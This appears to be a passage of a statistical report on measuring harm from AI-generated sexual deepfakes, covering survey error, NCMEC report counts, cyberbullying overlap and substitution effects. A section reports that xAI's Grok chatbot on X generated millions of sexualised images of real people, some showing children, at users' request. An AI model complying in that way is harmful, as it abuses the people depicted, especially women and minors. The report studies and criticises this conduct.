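Suppose that 100 of a survey's 10,000 respondents, or 1%, are victims. If 90% of the victims answer yes, and 2% of the other 9,900 respondents answer yes by mistake, the survey counts 90 real victims and 198 false ones. The total of 288 gives a rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and over two-thirds of the reported victims are errors.

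The errors outnumber the real victims because far more respondents are non-victims, and any of them can make this mistake. The same error rate hardly matters when the experience is common. If half of the 10,000 respondents were victims, the survey would count 4,600 people as victims, only 100 of them by mistake.

In general, if *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of victims who answer yes and *e* the share of non-victims who do so by mistake, then

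reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × e

and an analyst who knows *s* and *e* can recover the true rate:

p = (reported rate − e) / (s − e)

Errors also make changes in the true rate look smaller. If the true rate in the example doubled from 1% to 2%, the survey would count 180 real victims and 196 people in error, a total of 3.8%. The reported rate would have risen by less than a third.

The next table applies the second formula to the two surveys of victims. It assumes that 90% of the victims who could have answered yes did so. The error rates are hypothetical.

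| Non-victims who answer yes by mistake | True rate if the survey reports 2.2% | True rate if the survey reports 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| 3% | Impossible | 4.6% |

Modest errors would change the 7% figure fairly little, but an error rate of 2% would account for nearly all of the 2.2% figure. The apparent growth between the surveys is even more sensitive to errors. The rate in the later survey is about three times that in the earlier one if neither has errors, but about 25 times if both have an error rate of 2%.

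However, the error rate in 2023 was probably well below 2%. A respondent had to give three suitable answers in a row to be counted, which would have filtered out much random clicking. YouGov also checked for bots and for people who answered too fast, and staff read the written answers. Such checks catch inattentive respondents more easily than attentive people who say yes as a joke.

### Why men report more abuse than women

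The difference between men and women in the later survey is surprising, since most publicly known victims of fake nudes are women and girls. Mistaken answers might explain part of the difference, but only if men give them more often than women.

If men and women answer by mistake at the same rate, correcting for the errors widens the gap. With an error rate of 2% for both, the true rate would be about 9.3% for men and 2.0% for women, so men would be more than four times as likely to be victims, compared with 2.7 times in the reported figures. The gap disappears only if the error rates are very unequal. If the true rate were 3% for both sexes, 7.7% of the men who were not victims would have to answer yes by mistake, but only 1.1% of the women. That would be a high rate of careless or joking answers from men, though not an implausible one for an online panel.

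In the perpetration study, men and younger people were more likely to admit creating, sharing or threatening to share fakes, and men were also far more likely to say they had viewed them. The same groups report more victimisation, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026). Respondents who click yes to everything would produce this pattern, because they would be counted as victims, perpetrators and viewers. But so could young men whose friends all make fakes of one another, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from percentages alone.

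Other evidence suggests that the difference is at least partly real. In 2023 Umbach and colleagues found the same difference using another company's panels: 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said somebody had created a deepfake of them. The figures were 1.6% and 0.8% for threats to share one, and 1.5% and 1.0% for actual sharing, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Umbach and colleagues suggest that sextortion may be responsible, since earlier research found it more common among men, and an extortionist who gets paid has no need to publish anything. That would also explain why public websites are full of fakes of women while surveys find more male victims. Among Australians aged 16 to 18, boys were also more likely than girls to be targets when AI was involved, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). In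 the perpetration study, 56% of people who had shared fakes said the images showed men and 41% said they showed women, although careless respondents could have distorted this result too.

These surveys could all share the same flaw, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Women might also be less likely than men to learn of a fake, or less willing to report one. If no man answered yes by mistake and 90% of male victims answered yes, the true rate for men would be 11.3%. Women could have the same rate if only about a third of female victims answered yes.

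Researchers could test these explanations cheaply:

- They can include an experience that nobody can have had, such as abuse through an app that does not exist. The share of men and of women who claim it gives a rough estimate of *e* for each sex.
- They can ask everyone who reports abuse when it happened, how they found out and what the image showed. Invented incidents tend to produce blank or contradictory answers.
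- They can put the same question to the same people some weeks later. A real victim should still be a victim.
- They can remove respondents who claimed every kind of abuse, both as victim and as perpetrator, and see whether the gap shrinks.

The first of these checks is the most useful because the formula uses its result directly. It would still miss a respondent who gives a joke answer about fake nudes but answers the other questions seriously.

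The gap affects the estimate of average harm as well as *A*. Women in the survey reported worse effects than men, so if many of the men's reports are mistaken, the average harm of a real incident is higher than the survey suggests.

### From a percentage to a number of incidents

The formula for marginal harm requires the number of incidents in a given period, usually a year, but the surveys report the share of people who have been victims since turning 18. Converting that share into a number of incidents per period adds more uncertainty than most readers would expect.

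If a survey reports a 7% victimization rate, the true number of victims who know about the abuse is between about 4,600 and 7,800 per 100,000 adults. This assumes that the survey detects 90% of them and wrongly counts between 0% and 3% of other adults. Umbach and colleagues trace consumer deepfakes to late 2017, so the abuse could be spread over about eight years. With one incident per victim and a steady pace, there were between 575 and 975 incidents a year. But image tools have become much easier to use, and if half of the incidents happened in the latest year, that year had between 2,300 and 3,900.

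The plausible range for one year is therefore 575 to 3,900 incidents. Uncertainty about when the abuse happened contributes far more to this range than uncertainty about mistaken answers. Adding one question about whether the abuse happened in the past 12 months would narrow the range more than doubling the number of respondents would.

The assumption of one incident per victim also needs checking. In 2023, 1.2% of respondents said somebody had created a deepfake of them, 1.3% said somebody had shared one and 1.2% said somebody had threatened to. These add up to 3.7%, but only 2.2% of respondents reported any of them, which means many victims reported more than one of the three. If an ex-boyfriend makes a fake, threatens to post it and then posts it, that is best counted as one incident. Adding the three percentages would make *A* about two-thirds too high.

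### The reports that were not about AI-generated images

Official reports avoid some of these problems because someone files each one at the time, about a particular event. They have other problems, and the best-documented example comes from the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. The CyberTipline receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and technology companies. US law requires American companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their services.

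In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, these totals show a more than 300-fold increase in two years.

In July 2025, the New York Times wrote that companies had filed 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Its headline stated that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports. In January 2026, Bloomberg found that Amazon's reports came from scanning the data it used to train its AI models and comparing the files with a database of known abuse material. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

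So at least 78% of the AI-linked reports in those six months involved no AI-generated images of abuse. They were linked to AI only because Amazon had found the files, or apparent matches, in data meant for training a model.

The confusion arose partly because the CyberTipline's form has a single box labelled "Generative AI", as Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had interviewed NCMEC and technology companies about such reports the year before. A company might tick the box because a user generated a new image, asked a chatbot for one in words, or uploaded a known abuse image as part of a request, or because old material had turned up in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, readers of the report cannot tell which of these happened.

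Pfefferkorn sent the letter to NCMEC on the day of the Bloomberg story. In it, she argued that NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for at least a year, and that the public, journalists and legislators had misunderstood the problem for six months. The press release for a Senate bill had cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to correct the record and to redesign the form so that companies could state how AI was involved.

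NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow clearer reports, but that companies decide what information to provide, and a better form would not help if a company left it nearly empty. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint. NCMEC had also only just learned that Amazon deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which Amazon said produced "a high percentage of false positives". Many of the 380,000 reports may therefore have involved no abuse material.

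Both sides have a point. A better form would not have forced Amazon to explain itself. But Amazon's reports were probably automatic, so ticking a separate box for training data would have taken one line of code. Amazon could also have explained the increase in a short message months earlier. Pfefferkorn calculates that the average had jumped from 84 reports a day in 2024 to over 2,000, which should have prompted somebody to ask why.

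### What was left after the correction

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts Amazon's reports separately, more than 1.1 million for the year, and says they contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. NCMEC's page on generative AI breaks down most of the remaining reports.

| AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | more than 1.1 million |
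| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it by uploading a file and typing a request | more than 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no typed request in the report | more than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
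| Link to AI stated, but too little information to classify | more than 133,000 |

An analyst can get very different counts from this table. The broadest is 1.5 million. NCMEC highlights 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate abuse material, the sum of the three rows about users and such material. The narrowest count, of people who definitely generated or possessed it, is about 7,000, less than 0.5% of the broadest.

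Pfefferkorn's January conclusion that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material looks too strong given the later breakdown. The rows other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000 reports, nearly five times the total for 2024. If all 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024 carried the AI label, reports from outside Amazon grew about ninefold. Something evidently increased, but it may have been companies' scanning and their use of the checkbox as much as the abuse. A firmer answer isn't possible because nobody can classify 133,000 of the reports.

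Companies also failed to mark most of the files that NCMEC's staff identified as AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff identified more than 158,000 such images and videos in reports. Companies had marked just over 11,000 files, equal to at most about 7% of that total, even though NCMEC had added an option for marking individual files in October 2023. These omissions do not cancel out the more than one million reports that were labelled as AI-related but showed no use of AI by an offender, because the two errors concern different material and depend on the labelling habits of different companies.

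### What report counts can show

Report counts depend on what people and companies notice and what they choose or are required to report. A change in the law can therefore raise the count even if the crime has not become more common. Reports of child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline rose by 323% in 2025, and reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to a 2024 law that required companies to report these crimes for the first time. A change at one large company can have the same effect, since five companies filed more than 75% of all reports in 2025.

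The number of reports also differs from the number of incidents. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years, while a single report about a boy with a "nudify" app could involve thirty classmates. Much of the material is not harassment either. A picture of a child who does not exist is illegal in many places and may do serious harm, but no particular person is its target. NCMEC says it is tracking cases of pupils who make fakes of other pupils, but its breakdown has no separate category for them.

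Counts of identified people are more useful for *A*. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material from 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This figure is a firm minimum because each case involves a real child, but it is not an estimate of the total because most victims of online abuse never become known to an organisation like NCMEC. Victims themselves made only 5,700 of the CyberTipline's 21.3 million reports in 2025. That was more than twice as many as in 2024, but better publicity could easily explain a rise from such a low level.

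Trends in reports can be informative if an analyst follows one company whose rules and scanning methods have stayed the same, and counts victims instead of files. NCMEC's staff could also audit a random sample of 400 of the 145,000 reports about altered abuse files to estimate, within about five percentage points, the share that involved a new image of an identifiable child. Rereading the 133,000 unclassifiable reports would not be enough to classify them, because the companies left out the necessary information. Someone would have to ask the companies for it, as Bloomberg's reporters did with Amazon.

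## How many incidents would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of AI-involved incidents would not show what share of them, *f*, would have happened anyway. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without AI, so they have to infer *f*, either from patterns among victims or from how harassment changes when people gain or lose a tool. Bullying researchers had much the same argument about the internet before generative models existed.

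### The dispute over cyberbullying

Wolke, Lee and Guy (2017), in *Cyberbullying*, asked whether the internet had created new victims or only given bullies another way to reach existing ones. They surveyed 2,754 pupils aged 11 to 16 at five secondary schools in the English Midlands. Of the 807 who counted as victims of bullying, just 31, or 4%, were bullied only online. The researchers concluded that cyberbullying "creates very few new victims". They reasoned that bullies want to look dominant in front of people they see every day, so someone who torments a classmate online will usually do it at school as well.

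Other surveys found much less overlap. *Trends and sex disparities in school bullying victimization among U.S. youth, 2011–2019* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 72,605 American high school students, 63% of those bullied online were also bullied at school. *Overlap of traditional bullying and cyberbullying and correlates of bullying* (Wang, Musumari and colleagues, 2019) found that 49% of students in Taipei involved in cyberbullying were also involved in bullying offline.

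The 4% is a share of all bullied pupils, while the other two figures are shares of students with experience of online bullying. The table uses a common denominator for all three.

| | England | US | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as bullying | More than four times in six months | Once in 12 months | Once or twice in two months |
| Questions about offline bullying | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Questions about online bullying | 4 | 1 | 7 |
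| Online cases with offline bullying too | 85% | 63% | 49% |
| Bullying cases that were online only | 4% | 22% | 30% |

The thresholds probably explain much of the remaining gap. In a hypothetical group of 150 pupils who had trouble online in the past year, 70 had it often, and 60 of those 70 also had frequent trouble at school. The other 80 had trouble online only once or twice, and 30 of them also had an isolated incident at school. A survey of these pupils that counts any incident finds an overlap of 90 in 150, or 60%. A survey that counts only frequent bullying finds 60 in 70, or 86%, because it leaves out the pupils who had trouble online only once or twice, and they were less likely to have trouble at school as well.

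The number of questions may also affect the overlap. A pupil who answers nine questions about school and four about the internet has more chances to qualify as a victim at school, which raises the overlap. The Taipei questionnaire asked more questions about the internet than about school and produced the lowest overlap. Its overlap figure also combines victims with bullies. Among students who had been victims but had not bullied anyone, only 58 of the 194 who had been victims online, or 30%, were also victims offline.

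The two sides disagree less than their percentages suggest. The Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus had found an overlap of about 90% using a stricter threshold. Li and colleagues, replying to him, concluded that cyberbullying does add "a few new victims". A school of 1,000 pupils would have about 11 online-only victims at the rate in the English survey and about 57 at the rate in the American one.

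### Why overlap does not give *f*

Overlap is measured in people and *f* in incidents. If a girl whose classmates have called her names for a year finds a fake nude of herself in the class group chat, a survey adds her to the overlap because she was already a victim. But the name-calling might have continued with or without the picture, in which case the picture is an additional incident.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a boy who has never been bullied falls out with a friend, and the friend posts a fake nude of him. A survey would record him as an online-only victim, which would suggest that the technology created the incident. But if the friend would otherwise have spread a rumour about him, the incident counts towards *f*. Overlap therefore doesn't determine *f*, which could be 0 with an overlap of 90% or 1 with no overlap.

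High overlap suggests that fakes will often target pupils who are already being bullied. Each incident may then do more harm, since pupils bullied in several ways tended to have the most difficulties, but the overlap does not show what the bullies would have done without the tool.

Trends over time look more promising. If online bullying added to other bullying, the total should have risen as smartphones spread, and if it replaced other bullying, bullying at school should have fallen. Li and colleagues found neither change between 2011 and 2019, when the share of American students bullied online went from 16.2% to 15.7% and the share bullied at school from 20.1% to 19.5%. But about one student in six was already being bullied online in 2011, so the data may start too late to show either change.

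### Two Australian surveys

For AI-generated images, researchers asked the same questions before and after the tools became widely available. Walsh, Mathews and colleagues surveyed young Australians in 2021 for *Prevalence and characteristics of online child sexual victimization*. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) repeated two of the questions in March and April 2026 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*. One was whether anyone had shared sexual images of the respondent without consent before the respondent turned 18. The other was whether an adult had asked the respondent, online or by phone, to talk about sex or send sexual images. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues also asked victims whether any of the incidents had involved AI.

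| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,500, aged 16–24 | 1,894, aged 16–18 |
| Method | Interviews by phone, random numbers | Online panel, self-completed |
| Non-consensual sharing of sexual images | 7.6% (6.6–8.6) | 6.4% (5.4–7.6) |
| Sexual solicitation by an adult | 17.7% (16.3–19.2) | 11.3% (9.9–12.8) |
| Victims of image sharing who reported AI | Not asked | 26.0% (17.5–34.6) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect only the luck of who happened to be in the sample.

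In 2026, 6.4% of adolescents had been victims of image sharing, and 26% of those victims had experienced sharing that involved AI. That is about 1.7% of adolescents, which leaves about 4.7% who were victims of sharing without AI. Sharing without AI fell from 7.6% to 4.7%, sharing with AI rose from very little to 1.7%, and the total did not rise. The obvious reading is that AI replaced other means, in which case *f* is 1.

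But solicitation fell by more than a third over the same period. Only 8.6% of solicitation victims in 2026 said AI was involved, and image generators are unlikely to have stopped adults from soliciting children. If the 2026 survey detected fewer victims of every kind of abuse because of, for example, its method or the age of its respondents, it would also have missed some victims of image sharing.

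Epidemiologists call an outcome used in this way a *negative control*. The suspected cause should not affect it, but it has the same sources of error as the outcome of interest. If the control changes, those errors are probably the reason, and the analyst can correct the outcome of interest by the same proportion.

Neither research team made the following rough calculation. Solicitation in 2026 was 64% of its 2021 level (11.3 / 17.7). If survey differences caused the whole fall, they should have reduced image sharing in the same proportion, from 7.6% to about 4.9%. The 2026 survey found 6.4%, about 1.5 percentage points more than expected if AI had never arrived. Since 1.7% of adolescents reported cases involving AI, nearly all of those cases would be additional, and *f* would be about 0.1.

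So the same data give an *f* of 1 without the correction and 0.1 with it. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in solicitation was an artefact of the surveys.

| Share of the fall caused by survey differences | Image sharing expected without AI | Excess in 2026 | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | −1.2 points | 1 |
| Half | 6.2% | 0.2 points | 0.9 |
| Three-quarters | 5.5% | 0.9 points | 0.5 |
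| All | 4.9% | 1.5 points | 0.1 |

In the first row, total image sharing is below the expected level, so *f* takes its maximum value.

### Testing the comparison

Some of the fall in solicitation was probably real. Different people commit solicitation and image sharing. In 2021, unknown adults committed 87% of solicitation, while adolescents the victim knew committed about 72% of image sharing. Anything that keeps unknown adults away from children could reduce solicitation without affecting image sharing.

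One possible explanation for the fall in solicitation is the closure in November 2023 of Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats. Even in 2026, 12% of the victims in the survey named it as a place where they were abused, including 16% of the girls but only 2% of the boys. Solicitation also fell only among girls, from 26.3% to 14.6%, while the rate for boys went from 7.6% to 7.8%. If the survey had missed victims of every kind, the rate for boys should have fallen too. However, more boys on the online panel may have given careless answers, which would have hidden a fall among them.

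Repeating the calculation separately for each sex gives an *f* of about 0 for girls and 0.4 for boys. These figures depend on roughly 13 girls and 18 boys who said AI was involved in image sharing, so a few different answers would change them substantially.

The difference in age works in the other direction, because most respondents in 2021 were adults who could report on their whole childhood, while many in 2026 were still 16 or 17. This lowers the reported rate of image sharing more than that of solicitation, because image sharing starts later. Among the 2021 respondents, 35% of image-sharing victims first experienced it at 16 or 17, compared with 21% of solicitation victims. If the 2026 sample was spread evenly over the three years of age, correcting for this reduces the expected rate from 4.9% to about 4.6% and increases the excess to 1.8 points. That is slightly more than the share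 of respondents who reported AI, which would make *f* negative and shows how rough the method is.

The 2021 survey also included people who had turned 18 as early as 2015. If image sharing was already more common among its youngest respondents, 7.6% is too low a baseline and the estimated excess is too large. Reanalysing only the 2021 answers from 16- to 18-year-olds would correct this but would probably leave fewer than a thousand respondents.

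Recruitment is harder to correct for. The phone survey dialled random numbers, while the online panel sent 39,196 invitations and obtained 1,894 usable responses. People who sign up for survey panels may use the internet differently from other teenagers. On the other hand, Cubitt and colleagues point out that filling in a form alone feels more private than talking to an interviewer. That should make victims more willing to report incidents, perhaps more so for a shared nude than for a stranger's message. In that case, image sharing should have fallen less than solicitation even without AI, and the calculation overstates the excess.

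The apparent fall in image sharing from 7.6% to 6.4% could be sampling error, because the intervals in the two surveys overlap. Even if solicitation is a perfect control, the combined uncertainty of all four percentages means the excess could be anywhere from close to zero to almost three percentage points. Cubitt and colleagues write that their estimates align with those of 2021, given marginal sampling differences. That is fair for image sharing but not for solicitation, where the intervals are far apart.

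Timing is another problem, because both surveys asked about the whole of childhood. Victims in the 2026 survey first had an image shared at a median age of 14, and someone who was 18 in 2026 was 14 in 2022, when convincing fakes first became easy to make. Many of these victims' cases must therefore date from before the tools were common. The 26% probably understates AI's share of recent cases, and any *f* calculated from it averages over years in which the tools were changing quickly.

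The AI question was also broad. Victims were meant to answer yes if any of their incidents had involved AI, and the median victim had experienced two. A girl whose ex-boyfriend leaked a real photograph and whose classmate later made an AI fake counts as an AI case, though she would have been a victim without AI. Some victims of fakes, however, may have answered no to the first question because they did not regard a fake as an image of themselves.

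Finally, *f* includes replacement by any means, but these surveys cover only images and solicitation. If a boy who made a fake would otherwise have spread a sexual rumour, the surveys would count one more victim of image sharing but would not record that a rumour had been avoided. The comparison would therefore underestimate *f* even if it were done perfectly. A better control would be something that the same classmates do and that victims find about as embarrassing to report, such as passing on private messages. Fakes must also not displace it, which rules out rumours.

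Given these problems, any value of *f* between 0 and 1 is consistent with the surveys. They are mainly useful for showing that a stable or falling total is not evidence that AI merely replaced older methods.

### Sudden changes in access

A sudden change in who can use a tool offers better evidence, if its cause is unrelated to how much people want to harass one another. Suppose a region blocks "nudify" services. AI-involved incidents fall from 100 a month to 40, other incidents rise from 200 to 236, and neither number changes in a similar region without a block. The block prevented 60 AI-involved incidents a month, and 36 other incidents took their place, so *f* is 36 / 60, or 0.6.

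This *f* applies only to people the block stopped. Those who got round it were more determined and might have been more likely to find another method if they had failed. The estimate is still the right one for deciding whether to impose the same block elsewhere.

School closures in 2020 took away in-person school but left the technology in place. *The COVID-19 Pandemic Disrupted Both School Bullying and Cyberbullying* (Bacher-Hicks, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) used Google searches about bullying to estimate how much was happening. When American schools moved to remote learning, searches about school bullying and cyberbullying both fell by 30 to 35%. If bullies simply switched to whatever channel was open, cyberbullying should have risen, because pupils were spending their days online and could not reach one another in corridors.

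This result supports Wolke's view that online bullying grows out of life at school. It does not show that bullying at school would fall if the online tools disappeared. Searches are also an indirect measure, and the pandemic changed much more than where lessons took place. The lesson for *f* is that substitution is not automatic, even for people with plenty of time and a phone.

### Grok's images on X

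The largest sudden increase in access to AI-generated sexual images came in December 2025, when xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. The feature was at first free with daily limits. Anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports on an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. From a random sample of 20,000, the non-profit estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 that showed children. A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million. The newspaper also reported that Grok's output had surpassed the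 collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites within days. Another analysis, which TechSpot reported, found that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour from the other leading sites combined.

These counts suggest that *f* is tiny, since the images on the other sites would equal only about 1% of Grok's output even if all of them had moved to X. But the two counts may measure different things. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that a user once had to find a tool, obtain a picture of the target, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single public request did all of this. The count of Grok's images therefore includes pictures that people might otherwise have made with a private app and kept to themselves, while the count from public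 websites excludes such pictures. For those users, Grok changed who saw the image, which affects *k* more than *f*.

Image counts are also a poor measure of the number of incidents. Someone who asks for five versions of the same picture has produced five images but probably only one incident. Some users were presumably trying out a much-discussed new feature, so the rate in the first fortnight may be a weak guide to a normal month.

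The restrictions that followed could have provided a second experiment. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, although the separate Grok app remained free. On 14 January X announced technical measures to block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but the separate app reportedly still undressed people afterwards.

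Fontana and colleagues sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in about 51,000 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. A language model flagged likely cases, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 conversations, or 3% of those with retrievable images, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied.

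This 3% and the 65% from early January measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much of the abuse the restrictions stopped. The January estimate counts sexualised images in general, while the later study counts only conversations with an explicit request. The later study also leaves out pictures deleted before the researchers looked. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say that they cannot determine whether the abuse rose or fell. The evidence is poor partly because X refused their application for research access in late 2025.

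There also appears to be no study of what the excluded users did instead. Some could have paid, used the free app or gone to a nudify service, and others may have lost interest. A useful study would need daily counts on X from before and after each restriction, using the same definition throughout, and counts from the alternatives over the same weeks.

The later data give some indication of who would have found a substitute. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, of whom 669 had one case each. The other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine of them for 20%. Repeat users are more likely to have known about other tools or been willing to look for them. If all the repeat users and none of the others would have switched to another tool, *f* would be 0.56, even though only a fifth of users would have switched. The actual split will be less clear-cut, but a few persistent users can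 raise *f* substantially.

Replacement probably also depends on the target. Fakes of film stars were easy to find long before Grok, but someone who wants a fake of a private individual usually has to make one or have it made. About 23% of the targets in the sample appeared to be private individuals, though the model that classified them was right only about half the time. Analysts should estimate *f* separately for private individuals.

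### When a sharing site closes

In spring 2025 two events threatened the distribution of fakes. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sharing fakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites.

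The researchers used a method called *synthetic control*. For each section devoted to fakes, they found a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site whose combined activity had followed the same path before the two events. They used that mix to predict how many posts the section for fakes would have had over the next 23 weeks without those events, and compared the prediction with the actual number.

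Activity rose on all three sites. On a forum the authors call Website A, the section for fakes received 737 more posts a week than predicted. On Website B, posts tagged as AI-generated exceeded the prediction by 103 a week, while the number tagged "Fakes" did not change significantly. A board for requests on 4chan, an anonymous forum, received about 3,300 more posts a week than predicted. To check whether these increases could be due to chance, the authors repeated the analysis as if each of the other sections had been affected instead. The sections with significant increases stood out more than any of the others. However, 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so the request board would stand out most by chance one time in ten.

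The paper concludes that the two events mainly moved the activity elsewhere. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that many members of Reddit's deepfake forum had similarly moved to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the forum in 2018.

Migration cannot be the whole explanation this time. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts, or roughly 130 a week if spread evenly over its seven years. Unless it was far busier at the end, its users could not have supplied the increase on Website A, let alone on all three sites. AI-generated material was probably growing quickly anyway as tools improved. The comparison sections, which contain ordinary pornography, would not have shared that growth, so the method would count it as an effect of the law and the closure. The timing supports this suspicion, because posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in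 March, before either event. The paper attributes this early rise to people anticipating the new law or reacting to British regulation. 4chan had also been offline for much of the second half of April.

A more basic limitation for estimating *f* is that the study does not test what people would do if they could no longer make fakes easily. When MrDeepfakes closed, its users lost a place to share fakes and discuss how to make them, but they kept the tools. The study suggests that closing one sharing site achieves little while others remain open.

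The 4chan board could help answer that question because people were already asking strangers there for fake nudes when these were made with photo editors. Researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and classified 86% as requests for synthetic sexual images of someone, often a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. Because an archive preserves old threads, it would be possible to count how many such requests people posted each month before and after 2022, when image generators improved. If requests for AI fakes grew only as fast as requests for photo-edited ones declined, *f* among these users would be close to 1. A large rise in the total would suggest a lower value, though some of the increase might come from people who had previously made such requests elsewhere.

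### What a study of blocked tools would need

Nudify services are the tools most relevant to harassment in schools, and there appears to be no published estimate of how other harassment changed when one closed or a country blocked it. Counting the visitors a service lost would not be enough, because it would not show what they did next.

Ordinary bullying surveys are not precise enough to show how many incidents would have happened anyway. About 15% of American high school students report online bullying each year. Suppose that AI-generated images affect 0.5% of students a year and that a block halves that figure. The total would fall by 0.25 percentage points if none of the blocked perpetrators found another way to bully online and none of the students they would have targeted were bullied online in other ways. It would not fall at all if every blocked perpetrator found a substitute. To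 have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25-point difference, a survey would need more than 300,000 students with the block and as many without it. Overlap between kinds of bullying would make the difference even smaller, because a student who is spared a fake image but still insulted online remains in the total.

Following the people who use the tools would be more efficient. In the 2026 Australian survey, 1.7% of adolescents said they had used AI to generate pornographic content. To find 200 such users, a researcher would have to question about 12,000 adolescents, and more to find 200 who had made images of real people. The researcher could then ask them every few months what they had made, posted or said about others, and compare those who lost access to a service with those who did not. Many of them would be admitting to a crime, so the study would work only if they could answer anonymously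 and the researcher could still link each person's answers across rounds.

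## Measuring the harm of an incident

Estimating the harm ratio, *k*, requires two measurements of harm, one for AI-involved incidents and one for comparable incidents without AI. Both are difficult because nobody can observe how a victim would have fared without the incident. Researchers have worked on this problem for years with ordinary cyberbullying, and their results show how much of an apparent effect can disappear when researchers improve the comparison.

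### How an association shrinks

*Association of Cyberbullying Experiences and Perpetration With Suicidality in Early Adolescence* (Arnon, Brunstein Klomek and colleagues, 2022) analysed data on 10,414 American children aged 10 to 13 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a cohort study that follows the same people over time. The children were asked whether anyone had ever purposely tried to harm them or be mean to them online or in texts. They were also asked about suicidality, defined as past or present suicidal thoughts or attempts. Of the 923 targets of cyberbullying, 208 (22.5%) reported suicidality, compared with 577 (6.1%) of the 9,423 other children.

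An *odds ratio* expresses such a difference as one number. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. They are 208 / 715, or 0.29, for the targets and 577 / 8,846, or 0.065, for the others, so the odds ratio is about 4.5. The targets were, however, only 3.7 times as likely to report suicidality. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of rates widens as an outcome becomes more common. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm*, a review of research on bullying, warns against reading odds ratios as multiples of risk for this reason.

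Neither number corrects for confounding. In the following invented school of 1,000 pupils, bullying has no effect on distress at all.

| Home | Bullied pupils | Distressed | Other pupils | Distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of conflict | 80 | 32 (40%) | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| Little conflict | 80 | 8 (10%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| All | 160 | 40 (25%) | 840 | 120 (14%) |

Bullied pupils are distressed far more often than other pupils, but only because more of them come from homes with a lot of conflict (half, compared with one in seven of the others). The difference in distress disappears when the analyst compares pupils from the same kind of home. Regression makes this comparison for many characteristics at once.

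Arnon and colleagues added such characteristics in stages. The last two columns of the next table are rough estimates, calculated from their figures, of how many of the targets would have reported suicidality without the cyberbullying if each odds ratio were the true effect.

| Characteristics taken into account | Odds ratio | Expected rate without cyberbullying | Difference from the actual 22.5% |
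|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, ethnicity, parents' education | 4.2 | 6.5% | 16 points |
| Also family conflict, parental supervision, school, negative life events, discrimination | 2.5 | 10.4% | 12 points |
| Also psychopathology (symptoms such as anxiety, low mood and aggression) | 1.8 | 13.9% | 9 points |
| Also aggression between pupils offline | 1.7 | 14.6% | 8 points |

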